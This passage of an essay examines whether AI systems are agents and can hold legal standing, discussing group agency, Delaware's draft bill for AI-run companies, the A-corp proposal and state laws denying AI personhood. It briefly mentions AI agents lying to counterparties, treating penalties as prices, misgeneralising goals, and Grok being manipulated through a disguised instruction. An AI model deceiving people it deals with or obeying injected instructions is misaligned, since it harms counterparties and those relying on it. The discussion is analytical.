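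Strawson's essay raises a different difficulty for the proposal. He objected to philosophers who justified blame by its good effects, because that isn't why we resent someone who has treated us with contempt. Similarly, a fine's usefulness is a reason to impose it, but it doesn't make the agent a fitting target for resentment. A pragmatist may ask what practical difference this makes if the fine works.

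The difference matters whenever a fine fails to deter. An agent that treats penalties as prices will lie when the chance of detection is low enough, and will break a promise once keeping it costs more than the penalty. Someone who accepts that other people can make claims on her is safer to deal with in these cases, and this is a large part of why we trust brokers we can't watch. So even someone with only practical concerns has a reason to find out which kind of agent she is dealing with.

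None of the agents in these experiments and cases has given good evidence of being the second kind. If a shopping agent lies about a rival offer, the seller of the bicycle should therefore complain to the person who sent it or the company that built it, because they can understand why the lie was wrong and try to prevent another.

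## Corporations, and Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

A company can already do much of what people imagine an independent AI agent doing. It can own property, sue and be sued in its own name, and pursue profit for decades. It still owes its debts after all its founders and staff have left. Companies got this legal standing without anyone first testing whether they were agents, though some philosophers think many of them are. Lawyers and officials have started to adapt company law for businesses run by AI systems.

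### When a company disagrees with its directors

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some groups are agents in their own right. They count something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both together. Unlike a queue at a bus stop, a company with a board, accounts and a settled way of making decisions may have all of these as a group.

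The obvious objection is that a company's view is just whatever most of its directors think. List and Pettit answer it with a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe, the directors of a bakery company, have to decide whether to open a second shop. They agree that the company should open it if the street has enough customers and the bank will lend cheaply, and not otherwise.

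| | Enough customers? | Cheap loan? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views contradict each other, even though each director's own views are consistent. If the company adopts all three majority views, it will hold that both conditions are met and that it should not open the shop. It can avoid this by voting only on whether to open the shop, and the proposal will fail. Or it can vote only on the two conditions and act on the result, and it will open a shop that two of its three directors think it shouldn't open. With a third condition, such as finding enough bakers, each director could doubt a different one. Every condition would then pass by two votes to one, and the company would open a shop against the judgement of all three directors.

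Suppose another bakery company also votes on the conditions. One director says yes to both, and the other two say no to both. The directors are again split two to one against opening a shop, but this company doesn't open one. So the directors' views on a question aren't enough to work out the company's view on it. We also need to know what they think about related questions and how the company combines their votes.

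If each of three directors is equally likely to hold any of the four possible pairs of views on the two conditions, six of the 64 combinations, or about 9 per cent, produce the contradiction. In a very large group the figure rises to about a quarter. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule always gives a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent views from the members, gives the members equal weight, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A group that wants to stay consistent must give up one of these conditions, for example by letting some of its answers follow from others even when most members disagree.

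### Do only the people act?

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that when we say a group believes something, we are speaking indirectly about its members. Kirk Ludwig argues in detail that a group does something only in the sense that its members each contribute to it. On this view, Ana signs the lease, a builder puts in the ovens, and no agent beyond the people involved opens the shop.

Someone who holds this view can accept everything about the voting. If three judges at a skating contest give marks of 7, 8 and 9.3, the average is 8.1, which none of them gave, but nobody concludes that the panel has a mind of its own. Likewise, the directors chose their voting rule, and the "company's view" is just the rule's output.

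This is a good reply to the dilemma alone, since a formula applied to three votes is not an agent. A company's behavior over time is better evidence that it is one. If flour becomes expensive, the bakery company changes its recipes or its prices, and it will keep doing so after Ana, Ben and Chloe retire. A company that adjusts this way also passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agents.

The critic can answer that people make all these adjustments. List and Pettit agree that a group can act only through its members, but they point out that a person can't act without her brain cells either. The comparison is imperfect because brain cells have no beliefs, whereas we can often explain what a company did by what particular employees believed and wanted. The less well this works, the more we need to refer to the company's own views. It works well for a bakery with three directors, but badly for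 a bank with 80,000 staff following procedures that no current employee wrote.

List and Pettit also give a practical reason for holding companies responsible. If only individuals can be responsible, a business can be organised so badly that nobody is responsible for the harm it causes. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. The company was prosecuted for manslaughter, but the case failed because English law at the time treated the crime as the company's only if a senior individual was guilty of it. This is a good argument for making companies liable, but it doesn't depend on companies being agents.

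### From companies to AI systems

List extended the argument in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Companies and some AI systems are both goal-directed, can make a difference to the world, and are not human. So if a company is an agent, an AI system can't be ruled out as one just because people made it, or because it has no body or feelings.

He tentatively concluded that AI systems could, under some conditions, be morally responsible and hold limited rights, as companies do. He recommended that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if they can function as moral agents or somebody has taken on the liability. A stronger moral status would be a serious possibility only if AI systems became conscious, which he thought very hypothetical.

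The comparison removes a bad reason for denying that AI systems are agents, but it doesn't show that any particular program has beliefs or goals. It is weakest on responsibility. When a customer tells the bakery company that its bread made her ill, Ana can understand her anger and put the complaint on the agenda for the next meeting. The company can respond to moral reasons because its members can. Replacing the people who make its decisions with software also removes the people who understood the complaints.

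### How Delaware's AI companies would work

More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that their taxes and fees bring in over 2 billion dollars a year, about a third of the state's revenue. In 2025 the legislature passed a resolution on testing AI agents. A subcommittee then began work on rules for a trial (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). That work led to a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026). The bill would create a new kind of legal entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), and allow it only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules.

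Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) made the public case for the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, arguing that businesses will use autonomous agents whether or not the law is ready, and that a legal identity gives people who suffer losses "a defined target". If no American state offers that identity, they expect the activity to move abroad or to anonymous computer networks that no court can reach.

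Both authors have an interest in the plan. John Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership behind the plan. Norm Ai sells AI software for legal compliance, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Under the draft, she would chair the committee that admits companies to the trial, decide how much capital they need, and supervise them.

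An AIC would go through these stages.

1. An existing Delaware organisation applies to the committee, whose ten voting members also include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. It describes what the AI agent will do and whom it might harm, and confirms that it can switch the agent off. It can ask for exemptions from state rules, but the agency in charge of each rule can refuse.
2. If the committee approves, the applicant forms the AIC and becomes its only member, the draft's term for its owner. It puts in cash and adopts an operating agreement that summarises the AI agent's structure, abilities and training.
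3. The member appoints the AI agent as manager. The agent then runs the business and must record everything it does. The AIC can own property, make contracts and pursue any lawful purpose except banking, as long as it keeps to the purpose it has registered.
4. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC discloses who its member is, that the law limits the member's liability, that Delaware doesn't endorse the business, when the test will end, and where to complain.
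5. The test lasts at most 24 months, and the whole programme 30. The Secretary of State can suspend an AIC immediately if she has reasonable grounds to think that it is breaking the law or acting outside its purpose. The member can appeal to the committee she chairs.

The draft is narrower in places than the public descriptions of it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the member can be a person or an entity, but only organisations can apply to join the trial. An AIC may test its business only with "counterparties", a term whose definition leaves out individuals. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, introduces the plan with the example of Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market in San Francisco. Read literally, the draft would not let an AIC run that shop in the trial, because it could not sell to individual customers.

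### What an AI company knows and intends

In the Singapore case about overpriced ether, the court looked at what the human programmer had known. That test would not help if only an AI agent had noticed the other side's mistake. To cover that situation, the draft presumes that the company knows any fact that its AI agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. If the agent had written in its notes that some borrowers would soon have to buy at any price, the company could hardly claim ignorance.

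The presumption may be too broad. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, including a lot of medical research. An AIC that sold face cream might therefore count as knowing about an allergy reported in one obscure journal, even if the model would have output that information only in reply to a very specific question.

The draft also presumes that an AI agent intends everything it does and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. Lobstar Wilde, the AI trader that gave away its tokens, would count as having intended to give away a fortune. On Davidson's theory it did this unintentionally, because it believed the tokens were worth about 300 dollars. The theory and the presumption don't really conflict, because Davidson was explaining what an agent does, while the presumption determines who must prove what in court. A company could presumably use the agent's logs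 to show that the agent misread its balance, though the draft has no rule for rebutting the presumption.

### Who pays for a fire

Suppose an AIC supplies heaters to hotels, and the Secretary of State has set its minimum capital at 50,000 dollars. It has assets of 120,000 dollars, including 60,000 in cash, and debts of 40,000. It passes both of the draft's numerical tests, because its assets exceed the 90,000 total of its debts and minimum capital, and its cash exceeds 50,000. Then the AI agent buys a batch of cheap heaters without checking them, and one burns down a hotel, causing 500,000 dollars of damage. The company now owes 540,000 and has 120,000. If the creditors share this in proportion to what they are owed, each gets about 22 cents on the dollar.

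The hotel's owner would therefore want to sue the member. Under the draft, the member is liable if it used the company for fraud or for a wilful violation of the law, which includes breaking a law it should have known about. It is also liable if it allowed business that it should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The member loses part of its protection if the company was underfunded at the time, so the hotel might also argue that the company never had enough capital to sell heaters.

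Another provision could remove the protection altogether. The member must keep adding money so that the company stays adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. After the fire, the company would need assets of more than 590,000 dollars to pass the test again, so the member would have to add more than 470,000, which would pay for the hotel. But the draft also protects the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which provision prevails, and a member who saw a large claim coming might try to avoid the issue by dissolving the company.

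Critics have raised opposing objections to the liability rules. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would protect its owners. Jenkins himself asks why anyone would want to protect them. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found the protection too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

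The bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that it works "like any limited liability company", but there is at least one difference. If the human manager of an ordinary company carelessly sells a dangerous heater, the victim can usually sue both the company and the manager. An AI manager has no money of its own, so the victim loses one source of compensation. Disclosure doesn't make up for this, because it reaches only those who deal with the company. A hotel that read the notice could buy its heaters elsewhere, but the notice wouldn't warn the hotel's guests.

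### Questions from Congress

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. According to TechSpot, he asked for documents about safety assessments and the industry's part in the plan, and warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office told a journalist that it was reviewing the letter.

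In its press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the committee also accuses Delaware of a "Lack of Transparency". This complaint has some basis, because the draft would exempt the records companies submit to the state from Delaware's freedom of information law. The public would learn about the trial mainly from a compulsory final report and any other reports the supervising committee chose to publish.

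Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill. The legislature next meets in January 2027, so no AICs exist as of December 2026.

### The company is the party, not the AI

An AIC's contracts, property and debts would belong to the company, not to the AI agent that manages it. If the heater company's member replaced its manager with a model from another developer, the new manager would take over the same stock and contracts, and the company would still owe the hotel for the fire. The old manager would take none of these with it, even if the member then used it in another business. If the company had no AI manager, the member would run it and have 30 days to appoint a new one.

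The draft gives the AI agent a legal role that American law has not usually given to software. It is "an agent of the AIC", so it can bind the company as a human broker binds her client, and in rules about the manager, the word "person" includes it. The operating agreement binds the AI agent, the member and the company, but only the member and the company can enforce it. The member receives the profits and may retrain the agent or close the company at any time.

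Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft only the member can sue in the company's name to enforce the company's rights. The member also owes the company duties of loyalty and care. If the member broke them, for example by selling the company's heaters cheaply to a friend, no one but the member could sue it on the company's behalf. The AI manager might notice and record the loss, but it could not go to court.

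### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, as a way to find AI agents that the law can influence, a problem that Delaware's draft mostly does not address. Like an AIC, an A-corp would be a company that people own and AI systems run. Its owners would have to be identifiable, and would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

The new element is a digital certificate, which an A-corp would have to use to sign a contract, borrow money or spend its funds. Without the certificate, none of these would legally count as an act of the company. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then give other AI systems limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to 200 dollars on advertising.

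Arbel and colleagues expect this to sort AI systems into stable groups. A manager whose goal is to sell translated novels, for example, needs money and computing power. If it gives spending rights to a system whose only goal is to place as many advertisements as possible, that system will use up money the manager needs. Managers therefore have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and A-corps that share control carelessly will tend to run out of money. A fine would then make a group's shared goals harder to achieve, which would give the group a reason to obey the law. The argument doesn't depend on the systems being conscious.

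It does require them to be competent. A manager has to find out what another system is really pursuing, which was hard even for the researchers who trained the CoinRun program. The manager also has to protect the certificate. The stranger who got Grok to pass on a disguised instruction got the money without sharing Grok's goals. Limited permissions would reduce such losses but not prevent them.

Delaware's rules would weaken the incentive that a fine gives an AI manager. Suppose that, before the fire, a court fines the heater company 30,000 dollars. Its cash falls from 60,000 to 30,000, and the member has to add 20,000 to bring it back to the minimum. The AI manager ends up with only 10,000 dollars less to work with. These rules make sense if the aim is to make the member choose a better AI agent, but much less sense if the aim is to influence the agent directly.

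### A company with no members

Both proposals require an owner. In articles from 2014 and 2015, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already allow a company without one. A founder would set up a limited liability company and adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides. The founder would transfer the program and some money to the company, then resign as its only member, leaving the company with the money but no owner.

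Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern replied that some states let a company's operating agreement change this rule. He also suggested that two companies could own each other, so that each had a member but no human owned either. Other scholars have disputed his reading of the statutes, and a court might refuse to accept such an arrangement.

Nay made a related claim in a 2023 essay in *Science*, that several states' laws don't clearly stop an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. But Patibanda-Sanchez thought an AI system probably couldn't start a limited liability company in Delaware because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology.

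The program in Bayern's scheme would have more power than an AIC's manager, since nobody could retrain it or close the company at will. But the program would still own nothing, because the money would belong to the company. If the company cheated a supplier, the supplier could sue it and might win its whole balance, but there would be no member to sue for any remaining loss.

Delaware's draft rules out the simple version of the scheme, because an AIC must have one member and is dissolved when it has none. An AIC also can't be the member of another AIC. But an ordinary limited liability company can be the member, and nothing in the draft seems to stop the AIC from later buying that company. The two would then own each other, as Bayern suggested. The committee might notice and end the trial, but a permanent law would need to prohibit this arrangement.

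### Laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho, by contrast, passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2024 Utah prohibited its public bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and a similar list of other things that also includes bodies of water, plants and the weather.

These laws wouldn't necessarily affect an AIC. A court in Utah could treat it as a company, as it would any other Delaware business, and still refuse to treat its AI manager as a person.

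A bill in Ohio would go further. House Bill 469, which state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood, and prevent them from owning property or marrying. It would also bar them from serving as directors or managers of a company, the job that Delaware wants to give them. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by 31 December 2026, when Ohio's current legislative session ends.

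### Shielding people from liability

The best-known argument against giving AI systems legal personhood comes from *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), by Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They were responding to the European Parliament's suggestion that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons". They accepted that the law could make AI systems legal persons. Their objection, which doesn't depend on what the systems are like, was that people would use such persons to avoid paying for harm, and that an artificial person with rights might violate other people's rights when nobody could effectively hold it to account.

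One of their examples is the International Tin Council, which a group of governments set up to keep the price of tin stable. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal traders. The creditors sued the governments, but Britain's highest court decided in 1989 that the debts were the Council's alone. Humans made all the Council's decisions, without AI, but its status as a separate legal person still protected the governments behind those decisions from its creditors.

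The usual reply is that companies already protect their owners from liability, and most people think the benefits outweigh the harms, because few would invest in a bakery if they could lose their homes over a fire there. Anyone who uses an AI agent in business can also form an ordinary company to operate it. Bryson and her co-authors would have to show that AI makes the problem worse.

There are two reasons to think it does. First, an owner can set up a hundred companies with AI managers more cheaply than she can hire a hundred human managers, and she can give each company only the minimum capital. Second, a human manager who sees that a product is dangerous may refuse to sell it, because she could be sued or sent to prison, or because she doesn't want to hurt anyone. Delaware's draft partly addresses the first problem with its capital requirement and its committee. Whether an AI manager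 would also refuse to sell a dangerous product depends entirely on the AI agent that the member chooses.

This objection applies more to limited liability than to legal identity. A legislature could give an AI-run company a name, a register entry and a bank account, and still make the member liable for everything the company does. Victims would then have the "defined target" that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want, and could also collect damages from the member. Fewer businesses would join the trial on those terms, because limited liability is their incentive to take part, according to Zeberkiewicz.

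### What each side assumes about agency

Most people on both sides don't need to take a position on whether AI systems are agents, even though the two sides seem to disagree about it. An exception is Rhee (2024), who bases personhood on an AI system's own characteristics in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*. Rhee argues that an AI system with self-awareness, agency and "unique intelligence" would be a person in fact, and that the law could then let it manage a company in its own right.

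| Position | Who or what is the legal party | What it assumes about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rhee | The AI itself, at some future time | It is self-aware and an agent |
| List | Possibly the AI itself | It has beliefs and goals, and can respond to moral reasons if it is to be responsible |
| Arbel and colleagues | The A-corp | It pursues goals and changes its behaviour to avoid losses |
| Delaware's draft | The AIC | It can pursue set goals without routine supervision |
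| Bayern | The company without members | It produces decisions that a company can carry out |
| Idaho and Utah | People and ordinary organisations | Nothing |
| Bryson, Diamantis and Grant | People and ordinary organisations | Penalties on it would not protect victims well enough |

Idaho and Utah can't be assuming that AI systems are not agents, because their laws treat animals the same way, and a horse is plainly an agent. The Ohio bill makes a claim about whether AI systems are sentient, not about whether they are agents. Bryson and her co-authors could accept that an AI system acts for reasons and still want its owner to pay.

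Delaware's draft comes closest to requiring agency. It defines an AI agent as software that perceives its surroundings, makes autonomous decisions, and acts to achieve "specific, predetermined goals". This resembles minimal agency, but the word "predetermined" assumes that the software pursues the goals the member gave it. The people who trained the CoinRun program could have signed the same statement. A company's liability also wouldn't depend on whether its software met the definition. If the heater company's manager turned out to be following a fixed list of rules, the member might be in trouble with the committee, but the company would still owe the hotel for the fire.

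The same is true of ordinary companies. A company formed to hold a single empty house, with no staff and no plans, can own property and be sued just as a bank can. If List and Pettit are right, the bank is also an agent because of how it makes and carries out decisions, which it could do without being registered. A group of friends who run a food bank together may be an agent in List and Pettit's sense even if the group isn't registered.

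Legal standing is therefore poor evidence that something is an agent. Agency might be a good reason to give an AI system legal standing, as Rhee and List suggest, but the system would have to be an agent already. Registering an AIC would give the hotel's owner a company to sue and perhaps some money to collect, but it wouldn't make the AI manager any more capable of understanding why she was angry.
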